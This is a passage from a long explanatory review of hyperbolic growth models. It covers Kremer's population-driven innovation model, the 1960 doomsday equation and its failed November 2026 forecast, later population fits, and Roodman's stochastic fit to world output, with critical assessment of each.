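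Between 1960 and 1993, American technology improved by about 1% a year, while the number of researchers contributing to it grew by about 4% a year. That gives a φ of −3. But Jones and Romer suggest that everyone may contribute ideas, not just the people statisticians label as researchers. In that case, the number of people seeking ideas grew by only about 1% a year, and φ is 0. They also suggest that technology may have improved twice as fast, because statistics leave out gains such as longer lives. If both suggestions are right, φ is 0.5.

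| φ | Where the value comes from | B if land's share is 1/3 | B if land's share is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Kremer's simple model | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | counting everyone, with faster true progress | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| 0 | counting everyone | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| −2.1 | Bloom and colleagues | −0.03 | 0.69 |
| −3 | counting only researchers | −0.33 | 0.60 |

The last column shows that land's share matters as much as φ. Kremer calls one-third a generous estimate, because landlords usually take less than half of a sharecropper's harvest and even very poor economies devote some work to clothing, shelter and preparing food. When he adds capital to the model, he uses 0.1 as an example. People can make more tools and buildings as their numbers grow, so land becomes the only input that gets scarcer. With a land share of 0.1, growth accelerates even at a φ of −2.1, and φ would have to fall to −9 before the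 acceleration stopped. But 0.1 is only an illustration, and it seems low for a world in which nearly everyone farmed.

I think modern estimates of φ are a poor guide to ancient history, because they describe what happened when rich countries hired many more specialists, whereas the model is about farmers and craftsmen who improve their methods as they work. Counting everyone seems closer to that, and it gives a B well above 0 for either land share. But nobody has measured φ for the farming era, so a weaker form of Garfinkel's objection stands, which is that the theory allows both strong acceleration and hardly any. We can't work out φ from a fitted curve either, because Roodman's estimate of 0.55 for B would follow from a φ of about −0.35 with a land share of one-third, or −3.5 with a land share of 0.1.

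Kremer's own estimate of φ, 0.4, doesn't help much here because it isn't independent evidence for the historical pattern. He allowed for the possibility that larger populations make each person more inventive, then chose the values that fit both modern growth and that pattern, a historical B of 1.

Kremer has a better argument against models in which technology grows from existing knowledge alone and population merely follows. To match a B of 1, such a model needs a φ of about 4, which means that each doubling of technology would make technology grow eight times as fast. Technology roughly doubled after the Second World War without any such acceleration. Kremer admits that φ could have been 4 in the past and fallen since, but he finds this less plausible than a model in which research needs people.

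There is also a purely mathematical argument for acceleration. With a land share of one-third, growth is exponential only if φ is exactly −2. At any other value it speeds up or slows down. Roodman makes the same point about growth theory in general, arguing that steady growth appears only in models that assume it, so in theory Kaldor's constant rates are harder to explain than acceleration. This is a fair argument against expecting B to be exactly 0, but a B of 0.05 would be hard to tell from 0 in data this poor.

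### Doubts about the mechanism

Even with suitable values for φ and β, the model could be wrong about what drove growth before industrialization. Garfinkel thinks it overstates the role of innovation. In his reading of Chinese economic history, much of the growth between 200 and 1800 came from new crops, wider markets, and turning marshes and hillsides into fields. Better tools and techniques seem to have mattered less.

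In a comment on the review, Roodman replies that economists use "technology" for anything that raises output from given inputs, including institutions and culture, and that more people also means more societies trying out different arrangements. This answers part of the objection. A new variety of rice is an idea in Jones and Romer's sense, because any number of farmers can grow it. But draining a marsh adds to the supply of land, which the model treats as fixed. And if "technology" covers everything that raises output, it is less obvious that each person adds to it at a constant rate. Garfinkel doubts that institutions and culture change through a gradual build-up of ideas at all.

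He also offers a thought experiment, which he admits is a little unfair to the theory. Suppose the hunter-gatherers of 10,000 BCE had lived on a much larger Earth, with as many people as live today but only the technology of their time. If new ideas get even slightly harder to find as knowledge grows, the model implies that they would soon have been innovating much faster than we do. Few people would believe that, because schools, printing and laboratories presumably make each person more inventive, and the basic model leaves them out.

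Jones and Romer recognize that societies need patents, public funding or something similar to encourage invention, because a seller who charged only the cost of one more copy of an idea could never recover the cost of discovering it. They write that the institutions behind new ideas have changed dramatically in the last couple of centuries, but their equations treat the number of ideas per person, α, as a constant. If better institutions raised α around 1800, growth would have jumped for a reason unrelated to population size, and the model could not be used to predict when such a change would happen.

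Jones and Romer acknowledge that China is the hardest case for the model. Around 1300 it had both the best technology and a large, well-connected population, so the feedback between people and ideas should have kept it ahead indefinitely. Instead it fell far behind Europe. They conclude that only a remarkable and persistent failure of institutions can explain this, and that the failure must also have kept out foreign ideas for more than 500 years. If they are right, institutions can outweigh the effect of population for centuries.

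Comparing modern countries doesn't test the theory well, because ideas cross borders and a small country can use discoveries made by billions of people. Jones and Romer suggest that Hong Kong, despite its size, may have had access to more of the world's ideas than most of India did before India opened up to trade and investment. Comparing regions that had no contact with each other is fairer, and Kremer used this as one of his tests.

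Kremer also considers the possibility that richer people are more inventive, which would help explain why populous but poor countries have produced less research than their size suggests. A country that grew more crowded and poorer might then produce fewer new ideas in total. With a land share of one-third, this would happen only if inventiveness rose faster than the cube of income. Even then, the long-run prediction would still hold, because in a Malthusian world population grows in response to better technology, so income per person stays roughly the same.

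### When fertility levels off

Jones and Romer don't believe population can become infinite, since there is a limit to how many children people can have. They describe another version of the model, in which population adjusts gradually and family size depends on economic conditions. While technology improves slowly, births keep up with it, income stays near subsistence and population growth accelerates. Eventually population growth levels off, and further ideas then raise income per person. Income growth accelerates until it reaches modern rates.

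In Kremer's explanation, population grows faster only if families are somewhat better off, so income has to rise slowly as technological progress speeds up. Above a certain income, people start to have fewer children. For instance, when wages are higher, parents give up more income for each hour they spend on children, and women's wages also rise relative to men's. Once population growth can't keep pace with technology, income rises faster, which reduces fertility further.

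The figures for the West fit this sequence. Population growth fell from 1.01% a year in 1820–1900 to 0.76% in 1900–2006, while growth in income per person rose from 1.24% to 1.94%. Jones (1999), in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, built a full model of this kind. The model matches thousands of years in which living standards barely rose despite better technology and a much larger population, followed by a dramatic rise in less than two centuries.

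This version can also accommodate Kaldor's steady growth. If φ is below 1 and population grows at a constant rate, technology eventually grows at a constant rate too. Roodman finds this unsatisfying as an explanation of American history, because population growth in the United States fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, yet income per person kept growing at much the same pace. One possible reply is that the number of researchers grew much faster than the population, as it did between 1960 and 1993. But then steady growth depends on a rising share of researchers offsetting slower population growth, and it is not clear why the two should have balanced so well for so long.

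Jones and Romer expect world population to peak this century, so population growth will probably no longer support the growth of ideas. They list several things that could offset this, including closer links between countries, bigger cities and better education in places like China and India. They leave open whether growth at the frontier will slow down or speed up.

The best-known theory of the whole sequence is the "unified growth theory" that Oded Galor and David Weil published in 2000. It too starts with a Malthusian economy in which more people produce more technology. The main difference is the role of education. As technology changes faster, schooling becomes more valuable, so parents choose to have fewer children and educate them better, and educated people improve technology faster still. The fall in fertility therefore helps sustain modern growth in Galor and Weil's theory, whereas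 in Jones and Romer's sketch fertility levels off mainly because it can't keep up.

Coefficient Giving points out that Galor and Weil's theory and Jones's model both rely on increasing returns but don't predict explosive growth, because they include the fall in fertility. Once extra output stops leading to extra people, the loop that produced the acceleration is broken. An estimate of B from the Malthusian era therefore can't simply be applied to the present, even if the theory is right about the past. These models also make it harder to tell smooth acceleration from a few jumps. In Jones's model the same feedback operates throughout, but income per person stays almost flat for millennia and then rises sharply, which would look very much like a sudden break in the historical record.

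## What did the fits to world population find?

Researchers fitted curves to world population long before they fitted them to world output, because nobody had yet published an output series that went back to ancient times. Population is a good stand-in for output until about 1800. After that, incomes rose as well, so fits to population and output can give different values of the scale exponent B.

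### The doomsday equation

The best-known fit is by von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), of the University of Illinois's electrical engineering department. Their paper, *Doomsday*, began with fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in petri dishes, whose populations grow quickly at first, then level off as they compete for food and space. They argued that people might be different because people can communicate. Creatures that can't cooperate play a game against each other in which one's gain is roughly another's loss. People can form coalitions, and in the extreme case the whole population acts as a single player against nature. A larger coalition may be better at dealing with hazards and producing what it needs, so the growth rate could rise with population size.

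This is the growth equation with population N in place of output. To test it, they collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, taken from almanacs, encyclopaedias and the work of demographers, after leaving out those that seemed to copy each other. They then chose the constants that brought the curve closest to the estimates:

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here t is the calendar year. The exponent is 1/B, so B is about 1.01, and each doubling takes about half the time left until the explosion date. They gave an error of ±5.5 years for the date and ±0.009 for the exponent. The curve typically differed from the estimates by about 7%.

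That is far smaller than the errors in the estimates. The narrow margin on the date therefore shows how closely the published figures line up, but is little evidence of their accuracy. Roodman also wonders how anyone did such a calculation in the age of the slide rule. He suspects that the researchers chose the date somewhat informally and then fitted the other constants around it, in which case the true uncertainty is larger.

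The early part of the curve fits newer population figures much less well. From 1650 to 1950, the formula stays within 12% of the figures that Kremer later used. For the year 1 it gives 95 million people, while Kremer has 170 million and other published estimates are higher still. The estimate that von Foerster and colleagues used for that date must have been well below 170 million, because their typical gap was only 7%. For 10,000 BCE the formula is too high, giving 16 million people instead of Kremer's 4 million. It therefore implies that population grew only sixfold between 10,000 BCE and the year 1, instead of 42-fold.

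They ran the formula backwards for fun. It gave a population of about 200,000 a million years ago, not far from Deevey's estimate of 125,000, and a population of one about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

### Friday, 13 November 2026

The year came from the fit, but the exact day was a joke, as *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* points out, because it was von Foerster's birthday. The date came with a serious warning that, because technology had always kept up with population, the great-great-grandchildren of people alive in 1960 would not starve but would "be squeezed to death". The proposed remedy was to cut the birth rate by about half, to just over two children per family.

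According to the historian Alan MacEachern (2026, carried by SciTechDaily), mathematicians and demographers wrote to the journal *Science* to call the work "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd", and the three engineers defended both the mathematics and the conclusion. Textbooks on genetics, ecology and demography kept citing the equation, usually without questioning it. Through the 1970s and 1980s, the equation predicted population better than most demographers did. In 1987, Umpleby published a note in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule".

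| Year | Formula, billions | Actual population, billions |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 |

MacEachern finds that population fell behind the formula from around 1993, while Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, finds it still ahead at the halfway point in 1994. This small disagreement hardly matters, because the growth rate had fallen below the formula's much earlier. In the 1960s population grew by 2.0% a year, faster than the 1.6% that the formula implies. In the 1970s it grew by slightly less than the formula's 1.9%, and in the 1980s by 1.8% against 2.4%. Population started that period above the curve and didn't drop below it until the 1990s, so comparing only totals would have revealed the change about twenty years late.

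The forecast is too high even allowing for the error margin on its date. Moving the explosion 5.5 years later, with the other constants unchanged, still gives nearly 15 billion people in 2020. For 2025, the original formula gives about 131 billion, according to NDTV (2026), which puts the actual population at about 8.2 billion. About 8.2 to 8.3 billion people were alive on the predicted day.

The economist Javier Birchenall called the paper a provocative warning about exceptional growth, not a literal prophecy, according to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026). In the same article, the demographer Peter McDonald said that fertility is hard to predict more than about ten years ahead. Joel Cohen, who has studied population for decades, said that von Foerster had described population growth correctly just as the description stopped being true, Dnews' *Doomsday* (2026) reports. Growth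 was peaking in the early 1960s, but nobody could see that at the time.

MacEachern thinks the forecast failed because the world did what the forecasters recommended. The birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level. Their subtitle said population would approach infinity *if* it kept growing as it had for two thousand years, so the uneventful day is not evidence against acceleration before 1960. The failed forecast does show that a relation can describe three centuries well and then fail within a decade or two, with no sign in the fit that it will.

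### Kremer's regressions

Kremer had an economic model, whereas von Foerster and colleagues had only an idea about coalitions. The simplest version of Kremer's model predicts a B of 1, and he tested that prediction directly rather than fitting a curve to the population totals.

Kremer's 37 observations run from one million BCE to 1990. He compared each period's average growth rate with the population at its start. The best-fitting straight line has a slope of 0.524, with a standard error of 0.026, so each additional billion people was associated with annual growth about half a percentage point higher. If the growth rate had been constant apart from random variation, the slope would be zero. The line also passes almost exactly through the origin, as expected if the growth rate is proportional to population. The doomsday equation implies nearly the same slope, 0.55.

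Three other population series gave slopes of 0.50, 0.52 and 0.82, although the last has only five observations. Kremer points out that random errors in the data should make the relation harder to find. If a population estimate is too low, growth after that date looks too fast, so small populations appear to grow quickly. But this argument doesn't cover systematic errors. Kremer thought that McEvedy and Jones, who supplied most of his figures, saw history as a series of bursts and plateaus, which would, if anything, bias the data against his result. That is hard to reconcile with their preference for a low total in 1 CE because it fit a rising curve.

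Kremer also let the data choose B:

| Periods included | Weighting | Estimate of B | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | longer periods count more | 1.03 | 0.081 |
| Without the last two | longer periods count more | 1.22 | 0.112 |
| All | none | 1.43 | 0.122 |
| Without the last two | none | 0.91 | 0.097 |

Kremer left out the last two periods in some versions because falling fertility may already have affected them. All four estimates of B are many standard errors above zero, so the regressions clearly reject a constant growth rate, but they are much less informative about B's exact value. At a B of 0.91 the growth rate rises by 88% when population doubles, and at 1.43 it rises by 169%. Kremer advised taking the estimates "with a grain of salt", since quite different values fit almost equally well.

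Two quantities that both rise over time can look related when they aren't, so he examined the residuals, the gaps between actual growth and the fitted line. If the relation is real, the gaps should keep returning to zero instead of drifting away. They narrowly passed this test, with a statistic of −4.25 against a threshold of −4.23. The Durbin-Watson statistic should be close to 2 if each gap is unrelated to the one before. It was between 0.84 and 1.52 in four of his five main regressions, which suggests that growth stayed above or below the line for long stretches.

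Kremer suspected a break around 200 BCE, with growth before then faster than the line predicts. He suggested that people may have been spreading into empty land, or that the break may be due to chance. He found no break at 1800 in the full data, but he did find one when he ended the sample in 1960. He thought it plausible that people became more productive at research around 1800. This concession is important because the step-change account predicts a jump around then.

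Kremer's line misses the early growth rates by a large factor. It predicts that the seven million people alive in 4000 BCE should have been growing by about 0.004% a year, but his own table gives 0.07%, nearly twenty times as much. This gap has little effect on the regression, which measures errors in percentage points, because 0.07 is tiny next to modern growth of 2%. Kremer defends this treatment because growth estimates for remote periods may be wrong by a large factor but can't be wrong by many percentage points. That is a reasonable way to handle poor data, but it means that the good fit comes mostly from the last few centuries, and the early figures could follow a quite different pattern without making the fit much worse.

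He checked that growth had sped up before industrialization. By his figures, population grew by less than 0.00073% a year from 200,000 to 10,000 BCE, by 0.037% from then until the year 1, and by 0.073% from the year 1 to 1600. The growth rate roughly doubled between the last two periods, but population was about twelve times as large in the later one (taking the midpoint of each period's population on a logarithmic scale). If the growth rate were proportional to population, it would have risen twelvefold. These averages support some acceleration during the farming era, though far less than a B of 1 requires.

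None of this shows that population caused the acceleration. Kremer notes that the calendar year explains growth poorly, because growth didn't rise in a straight line, but that an exponential function of the year can do as well as population or better. He replies that few economic quantities grew exponentially over that time and that his model has a theory behind it. That is a fair reason to prefer his model, but the regression can't show which explanation is right.

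### Regions cut off by the sea

Kremer's other test avoids most of these problems because it compares places instead of periods. When the ice age ended, around 10,000 BCE, rising seas covered the land bridges that had connected Eurasia-Africa, the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island, and people in these regions could no longer learn from each other. If the regions all started with the same technology and population density, the larger ones would have had more people, and so more inventors, and should have developed better technology by the time Columbus reconnected the two largest.

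| Region | Land, million km² | People around 1500 | People per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurasia and Africa | 84 | 407 million | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 1,200 to 5,000 | 0.018 to 0.074 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0007 | none | 0 |

Technology followed the same order. The Americas had farming, cities and elaborate calendars, but were behind Eurasia. Australians lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang, the spear-thrower and stone tools with handles, and had lost their ancestors' ability to make bone tools. The last people on Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer says that if technology had nothing to do with size, the chance of the four inhabited regions falling in this order would be 1 in 24, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included.

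Those odds make the evidence sound stronger than it is. They are right for a random ordering, but the regions differ in much besides size. A bigger landmass is likely to have more plants and animals worth domesticating, more varied climates and more routes along which crops can spread. Any of these could produce the same order without more inventors. With five cases, no statistical method can separate the explanations. The density figures also don't clearly rank Tasmania below Australia. Kremer argues that Tasmania belongs below Australia because so much of Australia is desert, but that is a judgement about land quality, which the comparison was meant to hold constant.

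Kremer also tried to predict the densities themselves. Starting from the world's density in 10,000 BCE, his model reaches 4.85 people per square kilometre in Eurasia and Africa only if population affects growth about six times as strongly as in his regressions. With that stronger effect, it predicts 0.056 people per square kilometre in the Americas, a sixth of the actual figure. It correctly predicts that density would hardly increase in Australia and Tasmania. Kremer thought these results were surprisingly good for such a crude model, and attributed the errors partly to poor data and differences in land.

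The regional test is still useful, because it doesn't depend on world population totals for ancient times or on anything that happened after 1800. It gives some support to the idea that isolated groups progress faster when they are larger. It can't determine the value of B or whether progress came smoothly or in bursts.

### Later fits

Johansen and Sornette acknowledge that the data fix the explosion date only loosely. Their computer search found many solutions that fitted almost equally well. A simple curve through the United Nations figures for the years 0 to 1998 gave an explosion date of 2078 and a B of about 0.53, half von Foerster's value. A later explosion date and a lower B can largely offset each other.

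Johansen and Sornette reached their published date, 2052 ± 10, by adding a wave to the curve, with swings that become shorter as the date approaches. The wave cut the typical error to about a quarter of its previous size, but it also added several constants to fit to a small number of observations, many of which demographers had produced by smoothing. Johansen and Sornette expected growth to round off around the explosion date instead of reaching infinity, and they took the slowdown since 1970 as a sign that the world was already entering this transition. But if both faster and slower growth confirm the theory, it is hard to see what population data could have refuted it.

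In *Globalization and Mathematical Modeling of Global Evolution*, Korotayev fitted a similar curve to Maddison's estimates of world output from the year 1 to 1973. The curve reaches infinity on 23 July 2005, and its B is 0.5, compared with 1 for population. His model shows how these two values can both describe the same history. It assumes that income per person above subsistence rises in proportion to population. Once subsistence is a small part of the total, output grows with the square of population, so its growth rate is twice that of population. That rate is proportional to population, and therefore to the square root of output, which makes B 0.5.

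The correlation between Korotayev's simple curve and the data is 0.9993, but the huge outputs of the twentieth century dominate that figure, so it is a poor guide to the fit in the early centuries. For the year 1, the curve gives world output of $4.3 billion, while Roodman's series has $78.4 billion. Korotayev's full model would do better because it also counts subsistence income, which the simple curve leaves out.

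Korotayev is more interested in historians' objection that von Foerster's argument treats humanity as one coalition, even though people in Tasmania, Hawaii and Central Asia had no dealings with each other before 1492. He replies that most people lived within a single connected zone long before then. A few thousand years BCE it stretched from the Balkans to the edge of the Indus valley, and it later took in East Asia as wheat, barley, cattle and sheep spread there. The spread of crops and livestock is good evidence of contact. But he also treats the population curve as evidence that the zone was connected, so the curve can't independently support a model that assumes the connection.

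Two 2025 papers use more than one curve to cover the whole period. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* finds nearly exponential growth from 10,000 to 3000 BCE, at about 0.036% a year. Growth then speeds up gradually until about 1700, following an equation in which the growth rate is a constant plus an amount proportional to population. Around 1693 the constants change and growth becomes roughly four times as fast. The pattern settles into a B of 1 only after this change. If the earlier curve had continued, about 0.8 billion people would be alive today.

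The exponential beginning may be largely due to the choice of data. The figures before 1800 come from HYDE, which contains many interpolated values. In Kremer's figures, population grows about fifteen times as fast between 4000 and 3000 BCE as it did before 5000 BCE, so there is no such steady start.

Drozd-Rzoska, Sojecka and Rzoska (2025), in *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene*, in effect repeat Kremer's test with 206 data points. They plot the growth rate against population on logarithmic scales, so the slope is B. B is close to 1 from about 1680 to 1966, though the line is bumpy until 1790. Before 1680, they find that the growth rate rises with population in some periods (10,000 to 5500 BCE and 1500 to 700 BCE) and is flat in others (5500 to 1700 BCE, 700 to 200 BCE and 1100 to 1680 CE).

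So they find acceleration in the early Neolithic, where the other paper finds a constant growth rate. Their 206 points are not independent estimates either, because they combined several sources, threw out figures that looked grossly wrong and smoothed the rest until they could calculate growth rates. Smoothing can create bends and plateaus, so the early pattern deserves little trust. The agreement after about 1700 is more convincing, since the population figures are much better and the two papers use different methods. A change of pace around that date is easier to explain with a jump than with one unchanging relation between population size and growth, although neither paper tests whether large random shocks could have produced it.

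Both also describe how the pattern ended. In the account by Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues, the growth rate has fallen steadily since about 1966, and population has grown almost linearly. The other paper's curve peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030 and drops to 5.8 billion by 2062. World population may already have exceeded that peak by November 2026, with about 8.3 billion people according to GeekWeek's *Data końca świata 2026. Czy prognoza fizyka była błędna?* (2026). The United Nations projects a peak of about 10.3 billion in 2084, according to the same article.

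## What did Roodman estimate, and how well does his model fit?

Roodman's technical paper, dated June 2020, is the most careful attempt so far to fit the growth equation to world output. He estimates B at 0.55, which means strong acceleration, and in the fitted model output typically reaches infinity around 2047. His published tests show that the model fits poorly over the last two centuries, the period with the best data.

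### How a shock changes all later growth

Roodman set out to correct a fault in Kremer's regressions, which treat each period's growth as the rate the equation gives plus a random error. This is adequate only if an error affects just its own period, and when B is above 0, it affects every later period as well. If a plague cuts output by a fifth and B is 0.55, the economy's growth rate is then about 12% lower than before, so output falls further and further behind the path it would have followed. An early invention has the opposite effect, putting output further and further ahead of that path.

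Kremer's method assumes the same simple kind of error whether an interval lasts ten years or a thousand, which makes it internally inconsistent. Ten years of growth consist of two five-year steps, and a shock in the first affects the second. Because gains build on themselves, very high outcomes over long intervals are more common than a bell curve allows.

To see how much this matters, Roodman simulated thousands of histories in which the true B was 0.552, each with the same number and relative spacing of observations as the real series, and estimated B by both methods. Kremer's estimates were within 0.02 of the true value on average, but their standard deviation was 0.136, against 0.05 for Roodman's. Roodman admits that the comparison was bound to favour his method, because his own model generated the histories. The results suggest that the fault makes Kremer's estimates less precise but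 hardly biases them, so it is no reason to reject his finding that B is above 0.

### The stochastic model

Roodman's alternative is a stochastic model, in which random shocks feed into later growth, so that it predicts a range of paths and not a single one. Output grows because people reinvest part of it, shrinks a little through depreciation, and moves up or down at random. In symbols, the change in output Y over a very short time dt is

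dY = (s × Y^(1+B) + δ × Y) dt + σ × √(Y × Y^(1+B)) dW

- The term s × Y^(1+B) is growth from reinvestment, with s and B as in the growth equation.
- The term δ × Y covers steady gains or losses that don't depend on reinvestment. A negative δ is depreciation, such as tools wearing out or people forgetting skills.
- dW is a random shock, as likely to be positive as negative, and σ sets how large the shocks are.

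Dividing by Y turns this into a growth rate:

growth over dt = (s × Y^B + δ) dt + σ × Y^(B/2) dW

Without δ and the shocks, this is the growth equation again, in which Y^(−B) falls steadily to zero. With shocks, Y^(−B) still tends to fall, but it fluctuates, and output in a simulated history becomes infinite when Y^(−B) reaches zero. In 1951 the mathematician William Feller worked out how such a process behaves, and the process later became a standard tool in finance. His results give Roodman an exact formula for the probability of any later level of output, given the current level.

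He used that formula to fit the model by maximum likelihood. He calculated the probability of each observation given the one before, and searched for the values of s, B, δ and σ that made the whole series most probable. The method can handle uneven gaps between observations, which is useful here because the first two are 5,000 years apart and the last two are nine years apart.

The same form that makes the model mathematically convenient also makes B control both the acceleration and the size of the shocks. Roodman warns that the model may misstate how random history was, and for recent decades it clearly does. His preferred estimates imply a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points for annual growth in 2019, but in his data, annual growth stayed between −0.7% and 7.3% from 1951 to 2019. With shocks as large as the model implies, growth could fall several points short of the predicted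 rate for years without being strong evidence against the model.

### Four sets of estimates

Roodman fitted the model to four versions of his output series. The last column of the table shows the growth rate that his estimates imply for 2019, calculated as s × Y^B + δ, where Y is output in 2019. Actual growth that year was 2.9%.

| Series starts | Data after 1950 | B (standard error) | Median explosion date (standard error in years) | Growth the equation gives for 2019 |
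|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million BCE | every year | 0.52 (0.03) | 2060 (9) | 4.9% |
| 1 million BCE | every ten years | 0.63 (0.04) | 2041 (7) | 8.5% |
| 10,000 BCE | every year | 0.43 (0.04) | 2073 (14) | 4.4% |
| 10,000 BCE | every ten years | 0.55 (0.05) | 2047 (8) | 7.1% |

He mildly prefers the last version. Starting in 10,000 BCE avoids the most speculative figures and the evolution of language some 40,000 to 50,000 years ago, which may have changed how ideas spread. He drops most of the yearly data because they contain booms and slumps. After a boom, growth is usually slower until output is back on trend. The model has no such trend, so in a fit to yearly data, slower growth after a boom would look like evidence that larger economies grow more slowly, and the estimate of B would be too low.

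That is a sensible argument, but the choice has a large effect. Using every year instead of every tenth lowers B from 0.55 to 0.43 and moves the predicted explosion from 2047 to 2073, a shift of 26 years, which is more than three times the standard error of 8. The standard errors measure uncertainty within one version of the data, so they don't cover the choice between versions. Roodman also tried distorting the ancient figures, which had a smaller effect. If the model is right, the output data seem to support a B between 0.4 and 0.65.

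Roodman's test firmly rejects constant growth in all four versions. He refitted the model with s set to 0, which leaves only a constant average growth rate and random shocks, and compared how probable the data were with and without this restriction. For his preferred series the test statistic is 61.7, and anything above 3.8 is significant at the usual 5% level. The result adds little to the arithmetic on doubling times, and Roodman did not run the same test against a one-off jump.

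The depreciation rate in the preferred version is 0.003% a year. Buildings and skills decay far faster than that, so the figure makes sense only if knowledge, which people rarely lose, is what matters in the long run. The standard error is nearly four times the estimate, so the data can't show whether there was any depreciation.

### Why nearly every simulated path explodes

Roodman had hoped that adding randomness would make an explosion possible rather than certain, but it made almost no difference. Starting from 2019 output, the chance that a path never explodes is about 10^−69. This probability is a property of the equation and is very weak evidence about the world. A path can avoid exploding only if shocks shrink the economy so far that depreciation takes over. In the preferred version, that happens when output falls below about $69 million a year, enough to keep some 170,000 people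 at subsistence. World output in 2019 was about a million times larger.

Half of all simulated paths explode before the median date of 2047 and half after. The median's standard error of 8 years measures how precisely the data determine it, and gives a 95% range of 2031 to 2063. Individual paths also vary because they have different shocks. With the parameters fixed at the preferred estimates, about nine in ten paths explode between 2039 and 2059.

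The dates are far less certain when the simulations start in 10,000 BCE. The median explosion date is 1527 CE, with a standard error of more than 3,000 years. Of the twenty simulated histories Roodman shows in his plainer account, one takes off by 3000 BCE, while others still haven't by 5000 CE. If the model is even roughly right, small accidents early on could have moved the Industrial Revolution by thousands of years.

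When Roodman starts the series in 1 million BCE and uses all the data, his model gives a 98% chance that humanity never takes off. In this fit, depreciation outweighs growth when output is below $77 million, and the series begins at $50 million, so a typical path slowly dies out. Roodman suggests that takeoff may really have been unlikely, and we are here to discuss it only because it happened, or that the model may be badly incomplete, which he thinks it surely is. The second explanation is much more convincing, because the 98% depends on which years are included. Using only every tenth year after 1950 lowers it to 61%, although nothing that happened after 1950 could have affected the odds a million years ago.

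### The growth that 2047 requires

The formula for the time left until the explosion gives a simple check on the date. If 28 years were left in 2019 and B is 0.55, growth that year should have been

1 / (0.55 × 28) = 6.5%

Roodman's estimates imply a growth rate of 7.1% at 2019's level of output. Measured in billions of dollars, output that year was 73,640. Raising it to the power B gives about 486, and multiplying by his s of 0.000147 gives the growth rate. Depreciation is too small to change this figure, which is an average over all possible shocks. A typical path grows about half a percentage point more slowly, at 6.6%, because ups and downs of equal size don't cancel out (a 10% fall followed by a 10% rise leaves output 1% lower).

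Actual growth was 2.9% in 2019 and averaged 3.6% a year from 2010, so the model's rate is about twice the actual rate. The model can be this wrong because it calculates growth from the level of output alone. If the curve had to match 2019's growth as well as its output, a B of 0.55 would put the explosion around 2081.

The predicted date has also moved later. When Roodman used only data through 2000, B was 0.60 and the median explosion year was 2031. Adding data through 2019 moved the median to 2047, which was still 28 years away, compared with 31 years in 2000. Growth of 3 to 3.5% in 2025 and 2026 doesn't close the gap.

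### Which periods the model gets wrong

Roodman reports that actual output since 10,000 BCE mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of 10,000 simulated histories. This is weaker evidence of a good fit than it seems, because he chose the parameters to make this one series as probable as possible, so it was likely to stay near the middle. The simulations also spread out so widely that a path can grow much too fast or too slowly for a century and still stay near the middle.

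A stricter test is to check the model against one observation at a time. For each period, the table compares actual growth in Roodman's series with the median growth his preferred estimates imply, given output at the start of the period.

| Period | Actual growth, % a year | Median growth in the model, % a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1700–1820 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 1820–1870 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 1870–1913 | 2.1 | 0.7 |
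| 1913–1940 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| 1940–1950 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| 1950–1960 | 4.7 | 1.6 |
| 1960–1970 | 5.0 | 2.1 |
| 1970–1980 | 3.8 | 2.8 |
| 1980–1990 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| 1990–2000 | 3.1 | 4.3 |
| 2000–2010 | 3.9 | 5.2 |
| 2010–2019 | 3.6 | 6.6 |

Actual growth exceeded the model's rate in every period up to 1980, except the decade of the Second World War. It has been lower in every period since, by three percentage points in 2010–2019. The model's rate quadruples between the 1950s and the 2010s, while actual growth falls. A smoothly rising curve has to underestimate growth during the boom and overestimate it during the slowdown that followed.

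Roodman tested for such patterns. If the model were right, each observation's percentile in the distribution predicted from the previous observation would be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100, and neighbouring percentiles would be unrelated. His preferred version passes the test for even spread (p = 0.49), though he suspects that 35 observations are too few to reveal a problem. It fails the test for independence (p = 0.007), and the two versions with yearly data fail both tests. Because the model assumes independent shocks, its standard errors are probably too small, including the 0.05 for B.

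He then repeated the exercise using only earlier data for each prediction, so that later data couldn't influence the fit. Fitted to the years up to 1700, the model puts actual output in 1820 at the 95th percentile of its simulated paths. The observations for 1870 and 1913 are also above the 90th percentile, even though the model was by then also fitted to the growth before them. The chance of three given observations all landing in the top tenth is 1 in 1,000. The chance of such a run occurring anywhere among the fourteen dates tested is higher, but still only about 1 in 100.

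In the same test, recent observations fall below the model's predictions. Roodman describes the observations since 1960 as low in the technical paper, while in the plainer account he counts four low values, from 1990 onwards. Growth in the 1960s was the fastest in the series, so it is slow only relative to a prediction based on the boom before it. The shortfall since 1990 is the safer finding because it appears whichever way one runs the test.

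Roodman concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past. His model also fits earlier periods poorly. For an economy the size of the world's in the first millennium CE, his equation gives growth of 0.15% to 0.2% a year, whereas output in his series grew by 0.04% a year. The ancient figures are too unreliable to support a strong conclusion, but his data do not appear to show steady acceleration during the farming era.

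### Population and income per person

Roodman also fitted the model to three other series, again starting in 10,000 BCE and using every tenth year after 1950. He used French income to represent the technological frontier because France was fairly close to it in both Roman and modern times, and because wage and price records give good coverage from 1280.

| Series | B (standard error) | Median explosion, starting from 2019 | Median explosion, starting from 10,000 BCE |
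|---|---|---|---|
| World output | 0.55 (0.05) | 2047 | 1527 |
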